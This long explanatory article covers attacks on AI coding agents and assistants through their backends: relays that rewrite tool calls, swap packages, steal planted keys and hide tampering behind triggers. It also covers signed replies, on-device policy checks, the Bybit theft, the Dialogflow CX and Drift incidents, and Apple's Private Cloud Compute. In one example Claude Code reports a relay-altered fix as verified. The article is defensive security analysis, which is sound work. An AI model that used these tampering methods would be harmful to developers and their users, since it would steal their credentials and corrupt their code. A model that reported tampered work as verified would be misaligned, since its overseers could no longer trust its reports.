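*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of 28 paid relays bought from online shops and 400 free ones collected from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the method. The researchers opened an account with each relay and used it to run a coding agent on realistic programming jobs inside a sandbox. They executed every tool call that came back and recorded the resulting network connections, file changes and programs. They counted a relay as injecting code only if it replaced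 a command or software package with one that an attacker controlled.

Nine relays rewrote a model's replies, one paid and eight free. One case among 28 paid relays is too few to tell whether paid relays are safer.

The researchers also let planted credentials pass through the relays, including keys to Amazon cloud accounts that they monitored. Someone later used keys that had passed through 17 of the free relays. Another planted key controlled a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50, and one free relay emptied it. This method cannot detect a relay that copies a key and never uses it.

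Two of the nine relays hid their tampering by limiting it to certain conditions. One began only after 50 requests. The other changed calls only when the agent was running without approval prompts on projects written in Rust or Go. A developer who tried either relay for ten minutes would probably have found nothing wrong. The researchers may have missed other relays whose triggers their tests did not set off.

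A trustworthy relay can also pass requests to a malicious one, because relays often buy access from other relays and the developer sees only the first. To study this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys. The decoys soon received other people's traffic, including 440 Codex sessions that exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval.

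A November 2026 survey by Wu, Zhao and colleagues, *What the Middleman Delivers*, found less tampering, with no confirmed injected code in 3,332 replies from 20 relays. The two results are compatible because the studies tested different relays in different ways. Wu and colleagues sent single, harmless requests with no credentials to steal, to relays with English websites that accept cards or PayPal. Liu and colleagues ran whole agent sessions, mostly through relays from Chinese-language marketplaces. Combining the results into one rate would therefore be misleading.

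Four of the 20 relays returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off, but none did so in a second round of tests 11 to 18 days later. Software on the device can easily refuse such a call, because the request allowed none. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. They may have added hidden text to the requests or counted tokens differently, and a customer cannot tell which.

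### A sound model and a false request

Training a model to resist prompt injection does not help against a relay that changes the model's replies. Even if the model ignores every malicious instruction it reads, the relay can still send the device the attacker's command as a well-formed tool call.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, tested both kinds of attack on five models using Agent Security Bench. Instructions injected into the prompt succeeded 42.6% of the time on average, and changes made by a relay succeeded 89.1% of the time. They caution that the higher rate does not make the relay attack stronger, because that attack skips the stage at which a model could refuse.

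They also demonstrated the problem by asking Claude Code to fix a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model wrote a safe fix, but the relay changed one line, introducing a well-known type of security flaw. The project's tests still passed because they checked whether the feature worked, not whether it was secure. Claude Code then reported that the fix was verified.

A call forged by a relay may contain an address that appears nowhere in the user's request, contacts or mail. If a malicious email supplies a false address for Alice instead, the device can trace the address to that email. A check that accepts only addresses from the request or the contacts would block both. However, a relay that has read the user's mail could choose the wrong person from the user's contacts, and the check would accept that address. If the relay changes a line of code, the device usually has no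 original to compare it with.

### Three defences on the developer's computer

Liu and colleagues tested whether four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, would notice an altered call. None checked for alterations, and at least 99.6% of the altered calls arrived in a form the agent could use. A permission prompt or a sandbox might still have stopped an altered command from running.

The researchers then tested three defences that a developer can install without help from the relay or the provider. The first is a policy gate, an action check that blocks commands which download from unlisted sites or install unlisted packages. The second, anomaly screening, scores each call on suspicious features such as risky commands. The third is a log of all requests and replies. Crosley gives these results, which come from artificial tool calls:

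| Defence | Altered commands caught | Swapped packages caught | Attacks with a trigger caught | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Log | Records only | Records only | Records only | None |

The gate's false alarms were all downloads from legitimate software mirrors that weren't on its list. An attacker who knew about the gate got past it in 100% of samples, because a permitted source can still deliver something harmful. EchoLeak and the theft through Claude Cowork exploited the same weakness.

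Anomaly screening misses calls that look ordinary. Swapping a package for one with a slightly misspelled name leaves the rest of the install command unchanged, which may be why screening caught only half of these swaps. When the researchers adjusted it to flag only 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of the altered commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

Even the original 6.7% false-positive rate would be hard to tolerate. Suppose a relay alters 10 out of 10,000 calls. Screening would flag about nine of them, along with about 670 harmless calls. The gate would block all ten and about 100 harmless calls.

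After an attack, the log can show which sessions went through a bad relay and which keys the developer needs to replace, but it can't prevent the attack. Neither the gate nor the screening protects those keys, because the relay reads them in the requests the device sends. The device can protect them only by keeping secrets out of those requests.

None of the three can show whether the model produced the call. An altered call that installs a listed package from a listed site passes the gate, even if the model's original reply didn't include that install.

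### What a signature would add

Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their replies, much as mail servers sign email. The provider would sign each reply with a secret key, and the device would check the signature with the matching public key. If a relay changed the signed part of a reply, the check would fail. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that offered this for tool calls.

As Crosley describes the proposal, the signature would cover the model's name, the tool and its arguments, the reason the reply ended, and a random number from the device. That list omits the user's request, so a relay could add an instruction to the request and return the resulting tool call with a genuine signature.

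Luo and colleagues built a system, sign-c, that closes this gap. Its signature covers four things:

signed record = (session, turn, hash(request), hash(tool calls))

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if the text does. The device itself hashes the request it sent and the calls it received, and refuses to act if either hash differs from the one in the signed record. The session and turn numbers stop a relay from reusing an earlier genuine call.

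Honest relays often rearrange a reply's fields or spacing, which would break a signature on the exact text. Sign-c first converts the tool calls to a standard form, so only changes that affect what runs will break the signature. It accepted all 694 unaltered replies in the tests, but the tests left out some kinds of reformatting, such as reassembling a reply sent in pieces. It added about 3 milliseconds to replies that typically took almost 18 seconds.

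A relay could also remove the signature and pretend that the provider never signs. The device therefore has to know beforehand that the provider signs every reply, and must get the public key through a channel the relay does not control, such as the installed software.

Sign-c leaves the model's ordinary prose unsigned, so a relay could still falsify the explanation that accompanies a tool call. This is another reason to build confirmations from the call's arguments. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), a draft internet standard, instead proposes signing the assistant's text but not the data structure around it, which normally carries tool calls.

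A signature also does not stop prompt injection. If a malicious email misleads the model, the provider will sign the resulting call because its model produced it. The device still needs an action check to test whether the call fits what the user wanted.

A signature also does not help if the attacker controls the provider's servers and can get forged calls signed. In *AEX*, a design for signed replies, Guan (2026) acknowledges that a malicious signer's signature proves only that this signer signed. A signature could still expose an attacker who had taken over a server that handles replies after signing. Flores adds that a signed falsehood gives the deceived party lasting evidence, which may help in a later dispute but does not stop the action.

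Another approach secures the relay itself. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) run the part of the relay that handles messages in protected hardware, and the device uses attestation to check that part before sending anything. The relay's operator can then neither read nor change the messages. This protects secrets as well as tool calls, but it too assumes an honest provider.

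### Which parts of a checker belong on the device

If the provider may be hostile, the device has to check each call without trusting anything the backend supplies. CaMeL fixes a plan from the user's words and tracks where each value came from. However, it was designed to defend against malicious content rather than a hostile provider, and its protection depends on who writes the plan.

Google's Sapien makes this dependence easy to see. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use one language model to write rules for a task and another to carry it out. The first model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. Suppose the user types "refund the person who sent me money last week". The rules might be:

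1. List the transactions.
2. Send money only to someone who paid the user last week, and only the amount they paid.

Ordinary code then checks every call against these rules. Even an attacker who fully controls the second model cannot make it pay a stranger. At worst, the attacker could make it refund the wrong person from last week's list. Tiffany and colleagues calculated that such rules would block 93% to 95% of attacks by a fully hijacked model on AgentDojo, and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks.

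If a hostile backend writes the rules, it can replace the second one with "send any amount to any account", and the device will enforce that rule. Tiffany and colleagues write that "an adversary-controlled policy is equivalent to no policy at all". Their percentages assume that the model writing the rules is uncompromised. If both models run on the same hijacked servers, the protection could fall to zero.

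Luo and colleagues tested CaMeL against a hostile relay. They found that the attack success rate rose from 14.5% to 50.1% when the relay tampered with the plan, because CaMeL trusts the plan it receives.

Each part of such a checker gives a hostile backend a different opportunity:

| Part | What a hostile backend could do with it | What the device should do |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | Claim that the user asked for a payment | Keep the request as the user typed it |
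| The plan | Add actions, or insert its own account number | Write the plan, or have the user approve it |
| The rules | Permit payments to anyone | Use rules that the backend cannot change |
| The record of data sources | Label the attacker's account as a saved contact | Label data when fetching it |

The code that enforces the rules also has to be on the device, and so do the tools or the keys needed to use them. Otherwise the backend could act without going through the device's checks.

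The device can easily keep the user's words when the request is typed. But if the assistant sends speech to the cloud for transcription, the backend also supplies the text of the request. The device would then need to transcribe the speech itself or show the user the text before starting the task.

Data is harder to trace to its source once the model has processed it. *AGENTCAP* treats provenance labels as part of the system's security settings and does not let the model infer them. The device can apply the same principle by labelling each email on download. If the cloud model then extracts an address from that email, the device can check that the address appears there. It cannot check a summary in the same way, because the backend may have added a false sentence or included private text from another message. The safest course is to treat any free text from the backend as untrusted, and as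 private as anything the device has sent there.

The plan is the hardest part to move because only a model that understands the request can write it. Turning one sentence into rules is a narrower job than carrying out the task, so a small model on the device might manage it for common requests. Alternatively, a second provider could write the plan. An attacker would then have to compromise both companies, but both would receive the request.

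If the plan has to come from the same cloud as the tool calls, the device can still limit the damage. It can reject any account number in the plan that does not appear in the user's request, as SIEVE does with values it expects the user to have supplied. This would stop the backend from inserting its own account, but not from writing a rule that allows payments to anyone. To prevent that, the device could apply a fixed rule of its own or show the user the plan before starting. Claude Code's users seem to read plans more closely than single commands, so users might read this plan carefully too. As with any confirmation, the device itself would have to write the description the user sees.

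### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion of the cryptocurrency Ethereum from the exchange Bybit, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The theft did not involve an AI assistant, but it shows what can happen when a device relies on a remote service's description.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required approval from at least three people. The signers prepared transactions on a website called Safe{Wallet} and approved them on small hardware devices made by Ledger. These devices keep the signing key off the computer, so a thief who takes over the computer or the website does not get the key.

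BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) traces the theft to a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer, which the attackers used to alter the website's code. The altered code targeted Bybit's transactions, much as one of the dishonest relays targeted certain programming projects. The website displayed a routine transaction but sent the Ledger devices a different one, which replaced the program controlling the wallet with the attackers' version. Once the signers approved it, the attackers could empty the wallet without needing the key.

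The harmful request therefore passed through separate devices that could have blocked it. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the hack to the altered website and "blind signing", in which a person approves a transaction on a hardware device that doesn't show in readable form what the transaction will do. The only readable description came from the hijacked website. Requiring three signers did not help, because all of them relied on that website.

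One signer admitted not checking the transaction on the Ledger's screen, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Checking it might have helped, but the signer would have had to interpret technical data that the device did not explain. CertiK compares the case to the theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital four months earlier, in which the attackers also showed signers a legitimate transaction and sent a different one to their hardware devices.

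The Ledger devices protected the key but did not check the transaction they were signing. A device that could interpret the transaction might have displayed "replace the program that controls this wallet", which would have looked different from a routine transfer. It could also have enforced a rule allowing ordinary transfers but blocking changes to the wallet's program, without relying on the signers to notice.

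## Hijacked backends: Dialogflow CX and Drift

The Bybit signers' hardware devices received the fraudulent transaction and could have refused it. The user's device had no such chance in two cases involving AI chat services, neither of which involved prompt injection. Security researchers found a flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX that let someone with permission to edit one chatbot take over others in the same Google Cloud project from inside the backend. In August 2025, thieves took access tokens from the other service, Drift, and used them to copy customer records.

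### One editor, many chatbots

Companies use Dialogflow CX to build chatbots and voice assistants for customer support, finance and health care. Developers can add short Python programs called Code Blocks, for example to look something up in another system. These programs run on Google's servers. According to Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026), all the chatbots with Code Blocks in the same Google Cloud project ran that code in one shared environment.

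A Code Block had enough privileges to replace the software that ran all the other Code Blocks. Anyone who could edit one chatbot could therefore alter that software for the other chatbots that used it. This required only the permission dialogflow.playbooks.update, which an administrator could grant for a single chatbot. For example, someone trusted to edit a bot that gives out opening hours might have been able to take over one that handles insurance claims.

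The altered software received the full history of each conversation and could send it to an outside server. It could also make the chatbot display any sentence as though the language model had written it. Varonis, which tested the flaw only in its own project, describes how an attacker could use this to ask customers to log in again. If a customer replied with a password, the attacker would receive it with the rest of the conversation. A Varonis executive told Axios that users could have given away insurance and financial details in the same way (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026).

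The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) reports that an outsider would have needed to obtain the edit permission to carry out this attack, and that chatbots without Code Blocks were safe. But a dishonest contractor or a thief with a developer's login would already have had that permission.

Once the altered software was in place, the attacker could restore the original Code Block, so the chatbot's settings would look normal while the altered software kept running. Google's logs recorded neither the replacement nor the injected code, and customers could not inspect the shared environment. The logs did record chatbot updates, so Varonis advises companies to search past updates for unusual users, network addresses and times. That search might miss an attacker using the account of a developer who edits chatbots every week.

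Companies can also set up a boundary around their Google Cloud services to stop data from leaving. The Code Blocks ran outside that boundary with open access to the internet, so the attacker could still send data out.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. Varonis published its findings on 7 July. Varonis knows of no attack that used the flaw before the fix, and Google told Axios it had "no known indication of customer compromise". But an attack could have gone unnoticed because of the gap in the logs.

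### When the assistant asks for a password

An action check tests tool calls, and a hijacked support bot can ask for a password without making one. The server sends the request, the device displays it, and the customer types the password, all as ordinary chat messages. The request is weak evidence of an attack because genuine support bots also ask customers to prove who they are.

As with a dishonest relay, better training of the model would not help, and the hijacked service might well sign the false sentence.

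The device has better evidence when the customer answers. A browser that stores passwords could compare them with what the customer types into a chat box and warn them of a match before the message is sent. This check would not depend on who wrote the question, but it would miss any password the browser had not saved.

With a passkey, the customer has no password to type. When someone sets one up, their device or password manager creates a pair of cryptographic keys and gives the website only the public one. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature. A chatbot can't collect the passkey by asking for it, and a link to a lookalike login page won't work because the browser will use the passkey only on the site it was created for. Login codes sent by text message offer less protection, because a customer can type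 a code into a chat as easily as a password.

Many websites still accept a password from customers who have a passkey, so on those sites the chatbot can ask for the password. A passkey also doesn't protect a card number or a diagnosis that the customer reveals in the conversation.

### The theft from Drift's customers

Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, puts a chatbot on a company's website. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* describes Drift as an AI agent. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. For each connection, Drift held OAuth tokens, strings of characters that let a program use an account without its password. Ordinary OAuth tokens work for anyone who has a copy.

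The thieves got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. They later entered Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens there.

The thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thieves ran searches on customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and exported large volumes of data. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys that might open other systems. On 9 August they also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic, a software company, found that one of its mailboxes had been exposed this way, although its Salesforce data was safe.

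CyberScoop reported Google's estimate that the campaign had potentially affected more than 700 organisations. One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the thieves entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days counting records and learning the system's limits. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds. They deleted the copying job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed what had happened from the remaining logs.

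Customers had pasted secrets into some of those support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, saw no suspicious use of them, and replaced them all. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, three days after the theft. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was a victim.

The thieves sent the tokens straight to Salesforce from their own computers, so an action check on the user's device had nothing to examine. They did not use the chatbot at all, whereas ShadowLeak needed an assistant to follow the attacker's instructions. A Cloudflare customer who had written to support could lose data without ever opening the Drift chat window.

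Salesforce could have tested the requests, and for most customers it had only one test to apply: whether the token was valid. It was.

### Why Okta's token failed

Okta, which makes login software, also used Drift, and the thieves tried its token as well. The token was valid, but the attempts failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from listed network addresses, and the thieves connected from an unlisted one, as Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains.

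Few companies set such limits. CyberScoop reports that the work is manual and slow, and every supplier has to say which addresses it uses. Setting limits for a service like Drift is still easier than setting them for a person, because Drift's servers stay in one place while a phone changes networks all day.

Expiry dates on tokens would have given limited protection. OAuth commonly uses an access token, which opens the account for one session, and a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens when the old ones expire. Salesforce's *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App*, an older guide, says that refresh tokens stay valid by default until someone revokes them. *Use the Default Connected App Securely*, Salesforce's guidance for its command-line tool, recommends that access tokens expire after 15 minutes, but the copying at Cloudflare took less than a quarter of that time.

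| Limit on the token | Likely effect on a thief who has a copy |
|---|---|
| Access token expires after 15 minutes | Leaves time for a three-minute copy, but the thief needs a refresh token to return another day |
| Refresh token expires after 30 days without use | None while Drift is using the token, because each use restarts the clock |
| Each refresh token works once, then Salesforce replaces it | Drift and the thief eventually present the same token, which can expose the theft |
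| Token works only from listed network addresses | Blocks the thief, unless the requests go through Drift's own servers |
| Token works only with a secret key | Blocks the thief, unless the thief can also copy or use the key |

The 30-day limit is most useful for connections a company has forgotten. According to CyberScoop, investigators identified one victim that may have been a former Drift customer, though they had not confirmed this. If Drift no longer used that company's token, a 30-day limit would have made the token unusable.

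Salesforce has since tightened its rules. From 11 May 2026, an app that connects to two or more customers' live systems must use refresh tokens that change with each use, according to Full Circle Insights, a company that sells software for Salesforce users. Docusign is adding controls to meet Salesforce's requirements, including the 30-day limit and address lists for refresh tokens (Docusign, 2026).

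This kind of theft has continued. In October 2025, thieves stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, but again failed to get into Okta's account (Okta, *First Drift, now Gainsight*, 2025). In June 2026, a month after Salesforce's deadline, the market-research platform Klue discovered a breach that exposed the Salesforce data of several security companies (Millward, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, 2026).

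### Tokens tied to one machine

The last row of the table describes a standard called DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. Fett et al. (2023), in *OAuth DPoP*, define how a program creates a pair of keys and has its tokens tied to the public one. With each request, the program sends the token and a short message signed with the private key:

accept only if the token is valid, and the signature matches the key tied to the token

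A thief who copies only the token can't produce the signature. If Drift had kept the private key in a file beside the tokens, the thieves could have taken both. If a security chip had held the key, they would have had to send their requests through Drift's servers, and could have done so only while they controlled those servers. That would have made the attack slower and easier to notice, but it would not have protected customers during the break-in.

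Chrome uses the same idea for the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Malware called infostealers copies these cookies from people's computers, which lets a thief use an account without logging in. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that the stolen data includes session tokens for AI services. Multi-factor authentication, such as a code from a phone, does not prevent this because the real user has already completed it. Even a passkey does not protect the cookie the site issues after login.

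*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes Chrome's defence against stolen cookies. The computer's security chip creates a key that nobody can export, and the website issues short-lived cookies. To get a new cookie, Chrome must prove it still has the key, so a stolen cookie soon stops working on the thief's computer. Google made the feature available on Windows in April 2026 and turned it on by default for Workspace customers on Windows in May, according to Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026).

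Google has observed a "significant reduction in session theft" but gives no figure. The stolen cookie still works until it expires, and the Cloudflare theft shows how much a thief can copy in a few minutes. Each website also has to add support for the feature, and it could not have protected Drift's tokens, which were on a server rather than in a browser.

### Keeping the key and the data on the phone

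With a device-bound key, an action check on the user's device could again cover an assistant's requests. Suppose a mail provider accepted a request to read a user's mail only if the user's phone had signed it. The assistant's backend would then hold no token that worked by itself. To summarise today's twelve emails, it would have to send a request to the phone, which could check the request and fetch them. An attacker who had taken over the backend and wanted the whole mailbox would also have to go through the phone, which could reject the request.

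The drawback is that the assistant could not read mail while the phone was off or had no signal. For a job that has to run overnight, the phone could instead approve a read-only token that covers only that day's messages and expires in the morning. A thief who stole the token could read at most that day's mail.

The phone can also limit what a hijacked backend learns by sending each piece of data only when a task needs it. In the Dialogflow flaw, the altered software received what customers had said earlier in a conversation as well as their latest message. A customer who gave a policy number at the start, in case the bot needed it, would have exposed it unnecessarily. Companies can likewise limit which services they connect. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

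Attestation could let a device refuse to send data to a server running altered software, but it would not stop customers from pasting secrets into a support request. After the theft, Cloudflare built tools that recognised its access tokens by their format and how random they looked. A browser could run a similar scan before the customer sends the request, and suggest removing anything that looks like a key. The scan would catch a token with a standard format more reliably than a password written in an ordinary sentence.

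## Private Cloud Compute: checking the server itself

A browser that removes access keys from a support request still sends the rest to a server the customer cannot inspect. With Private Cloud Compute, which runs Siri AI's larger models, an iPhone checks the server first and sends nothing if the check fails.

Apple built the system this way because it could not rely on end-to-end encryption alone. With iMessage, that encryption lets Apple carry messages it cannot read. But a cloud model has to read a request to answer it, as Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains, so the text has to be unencrypted somewhere in the data centre. A cloud company can promise to delete the text afterwards, but outsiders usually cannot verify that it does. The company may even break the promise by accident, for example when a new version of its software logs more than the old one did.

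### Apple's five requirements

Apple set five requirements when it introduced the system in 2024.

| Requirement | What Apple promises | One measure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it | Each restart destroys the keys to the server's stored data |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, without relying on company policy | Equipment that only routes requests has no key to decrypt them |
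| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff cannot bypass the protections, even during an outage | The servers have no remote command line |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot go after one user's data without attacking the whole system | A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can compare the promises with the software that really runs | Apple publishes that software |

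Non-targetability also limits what an attacker could read from a single hijacked server. A phone encrypts each request for a small group of servers, which a load balancer picks without knowing whose phone is asking. If k out of N servers can open each request, and the load is even, one hijacked server can decrypt a share of about

k / N

With invented figures of 10 and 1,000, that would be 1% of requests, and the attacker could not choose whose.

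Independent researchers have tested part of this design. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on iPhones and Macs and confirmed that it uses the protocol Apple describes. They also found that Apple handled access tokens less strictly than its documents claim. These tokens show that a device may use the service without revealing whose device it is. A "one-time" token worked between two and five times, and tokens from one Mac worked on another. Those errors would mainly help someone who wanted free computing. A value stored with the tokens matters more for privacy, because it could link several requests from the same device. Apple reduces this risk by ensuring that only the server that processes the request receives everything needed to make the link.

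### From published software to an encrypted request

Attestation begins before any phone connects:

1. Apple calculates a measurement of each software release, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the code changes. It enters the measurement in a public log, from which nobody can remove an entry without detection, and publishes the software itself.
2. When a server starts, its hardware loads only code that Apple has signed. A security chip, the Secure Enclave, holds a private key that nobody can copy out. Apple certifies each server's keys only after inspecting the machine.
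3. The phone receives a signed statement containing the server's public key and the measurement of the software it is running.
4. The phone checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the log. If both are in order, it encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can open it.

The phone's rule is therefore:

send only if the signed statement is genuine, and its measurement is in the public log

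Because the encryption key is tied to the measured server, an attacker cannot read a request by copying a genuine server's statement and presenting it from another machine. The phone would encrypt the request with the genuine server's key, and the attacker's machine could not decrypt it. For the same reason, a hostile relay between the phone and the server should receive only unreadable text.

The log also makes it hard to prepare a special version of the software for one victim. Phones would reject that version unless it appeared in the log, where anyone could examine it.

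Examining the software takes time and skill, though. Apple may publish a release up to 90 days after logging it, so phones can trust software that outsiders have not yet been able to study. Apple also releases only part of the source code, and Dittmar and colleagues point out that researchers cannot rebuild the finished programs from it to confirm that the two match. Researchers have to work backwards from the finished programs, which lack labels that would make them easier to read.

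On the device, a background program called privatecloudcomputed checks the attestation and sends the request. The device does not notify the user when a request goes to the cloud, but it keeps a record that can be read later. In tests on macOS 15.4, Dittmar and colleagues found that a model on the Mac produced the short previews in the Mail app's inbox, while a full summary of an email used the cloud. A malicious email can therefore reach a cloud model that has passed every check.

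### Moving into Google's data centres

Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only in Apple's data centres, on servers with Apple chips. Apple then extended it to Google's data centres, on servers with Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. The five requirements stayed the same, but Apple no longer designed all the hardware that has to meet them.

Any attestation must start from a root of trust, which is something the phone trusts without further proof, such as a key the manufacturer builds into a chip. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent companies. An attacker who compromised only Intel, only Nvidia or only Google therefore could not break the chain of verification (InfoQ, 2026).

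Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. Apple can add entries but cannot secretly change old ones. The ledger is meant to reduce the risk that someone tampers with or replaces a machine before it reaches the data centre. According to InfoQ, Apple tracks the components itself and does not rely on Google's attestation.

Many cloud companies already sell confidential computing, which isolates a customer's program from the rest of the machine. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes the aim of this approach as keeping the amount of trusted software small. The trusted software excludes the startup firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor (the program that divides one machine into several virtual ones). Apple chose to include these layers in what users have to trust, so it also applies its rules on publication and staff access to them. *Powering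 the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the open-source version of the host software that Google and Apple built to make this possible.

Phones still accept only software that Apple has approved, so Google cannot add a program of its own. But with the extension, users depend on more vendors, firmware and supply chains being sound, as Husain and Nguyen (2026) note in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*. A second root of trust makes it harder to produce a false report about the software. It doesn't help if the report is true but the software has a flaw, because both companies' chips would confirm the flawed version.

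Apple wrote in June that the servers at Google would gradually get the full set of protections during the summer preview, so early testers of Siri AI may not have had all of them.

### CVE-2026-20685

Drinor Selmanaj found such a flaw in Apple's approved software, in the program that prepares a server when it starts. Selmanaj is the founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). He was able to write files to the server with full administrator rights and to redirect its telemetry, the operating data it reports, to an outside machine (Sentry, 2026, *Beyond Prompt Injection*).

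The attacker had to control the setup data that a server loads as it starts. Apple's entry in the public catalogue of flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), calls this "a privileged network position". That probably means a dishonest insider, or an intruder already deep in the data centre's network. An ordinary user could not have carried out the attack by sending a request, nor could a stranger by sending an email.

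Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that the data leaked in the test included which app had made a request, the type of task, how long the answer took and how many tokens the prompt contained. The article doesn't list prompt text among the leaked data, but an app's name can still reveal something private, for instance if the app is for managing an illness.

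Selmanaj worked entirely in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, which runs the server software in a virtual machine on a researcher's Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* states that the startup process and the core of the operating system are adapted for this environment, but the programs that run on top are identical to those on a live server. The flaw was in one of those programs, and Apple's entry lists the real server software as affected. The test is therefore good evidence that live servers ran the flawed code, but it did not show that an attacker could have reached the necessary position in one of Apple's data centres, or that Apple would have failed to notice.

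Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3 and published its entry on 18 May 2026, ten weeks before Sentry's account. In the entry, Apple attributes the flaw to "a path handling issue", which it fixed with better validation, and warns that an attacker "may be able to leak sensitive information". The US cybersecurity agency CISA added a severity score of 6.5 out of 10 and recorded no known exploitation. The score, which counts only the loss of confidentiality, seems a little low for a flaw that let someone write files with full rights, because those files could also change how the server behaved.

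Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000, its maximum reward for obtaining users' request data, or other sensitive information about them, from a privileged network position. It offers up to $250,000 for obtaining such data remotely.

Attestation would not have stopped a phone from sending its request to the altered server. According to Cyber Security News, the measurement covered the approved programs but not the files on the server's writable disk, some of which could change what those programs did. A tampered server therefore looked the same to the phone as a clean one. Apple says the program that sent out the telemetry is meant to filter the logs to prevent accidental leaks. That program was approved, so an attacker who could change its settings did not need to replace it.

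One remedy is to measure the settings too, or to stop approved programs from reading unmeasured ones. Apple's servers do need some settings that can change while they run. According to ConductAtlas, the contents page of Apple's security guide in July 2026 listed a chapter on such settings and an appendix on what an attestation contains.

The case also supports Apple's decision to open the system to researchers. Selmanaj found the flaw with tools Apple provides for this purpose. With an ordinary cloud service, outsiders would have no copy of the software to search for a similar flaw.

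### Approved software that keeps a copy

A program can also pass attestation while deliberately doing something its users would object to. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this with a small model of Apple's system, using a photo service as the example. The real service, Apple Reference Image, sends raw photographs to Private Cloud Compute, which confirms that they came from a genuine iPhone camera and turns them into ordinary image files.

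The researchers wrote two versions of the server program. One processed a photograph and kept nothing. The other did the same work but also saved about 48 KB of calculations of the kind used to train a model. They entered both versions in their own public log. For all 27 test photographs, both versions passed the client's checks and returned byte-for-byte identical files. From the saved calculations, the researchers could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph almost perfectly.

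A phone in this position could detect that the two versions had different measurements, but it could not determine from a measurement that one of them kept data, because it checks only whether the measurement is in the log.

Husain and Nguyen make clear that their experiment doesn't show Apple keeping or learning from anyone's photographs. They approved the dishonest version themselves, whereas Apple would have to publish such a program where a researcher might find it. Their model also left out Apple's other barriers, such as destroying stored data at every restart and restricting what a server may log. The result concerns what the phone's check can establish by itself. Anything more depends on people having studied the software and looked in the right place.

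Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple state explicitly that such programs may not learn from what they process, restrict where the programs can store or send data, disclose everything the programs retain, and let independent experts verify this. Limits on where data can be sent would be especially useful because they also work against undiscovered flaws. If the server had been able to contact only Apple's own collection point, Selmanaj's telemetry could not have reached an outside machine.

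### An honest server and a misled model

Suppose Apple's software has no flaws and does exactly what Apple promises. A user opens a mail app that relies on the cloud model and types "summarise today's mail". One of the twelve emails is from the user's bank, with a statement attached. Another, from a stranger, contains hidden instructions.

The phone gets a signed statement from a server in the data centre. The signature is genuine and the measurement is in the log, so the phone encrypts the request and the twelve emails for that server. Nobody between the phone and the server can read them. The server decrypts them and passes them to the model.

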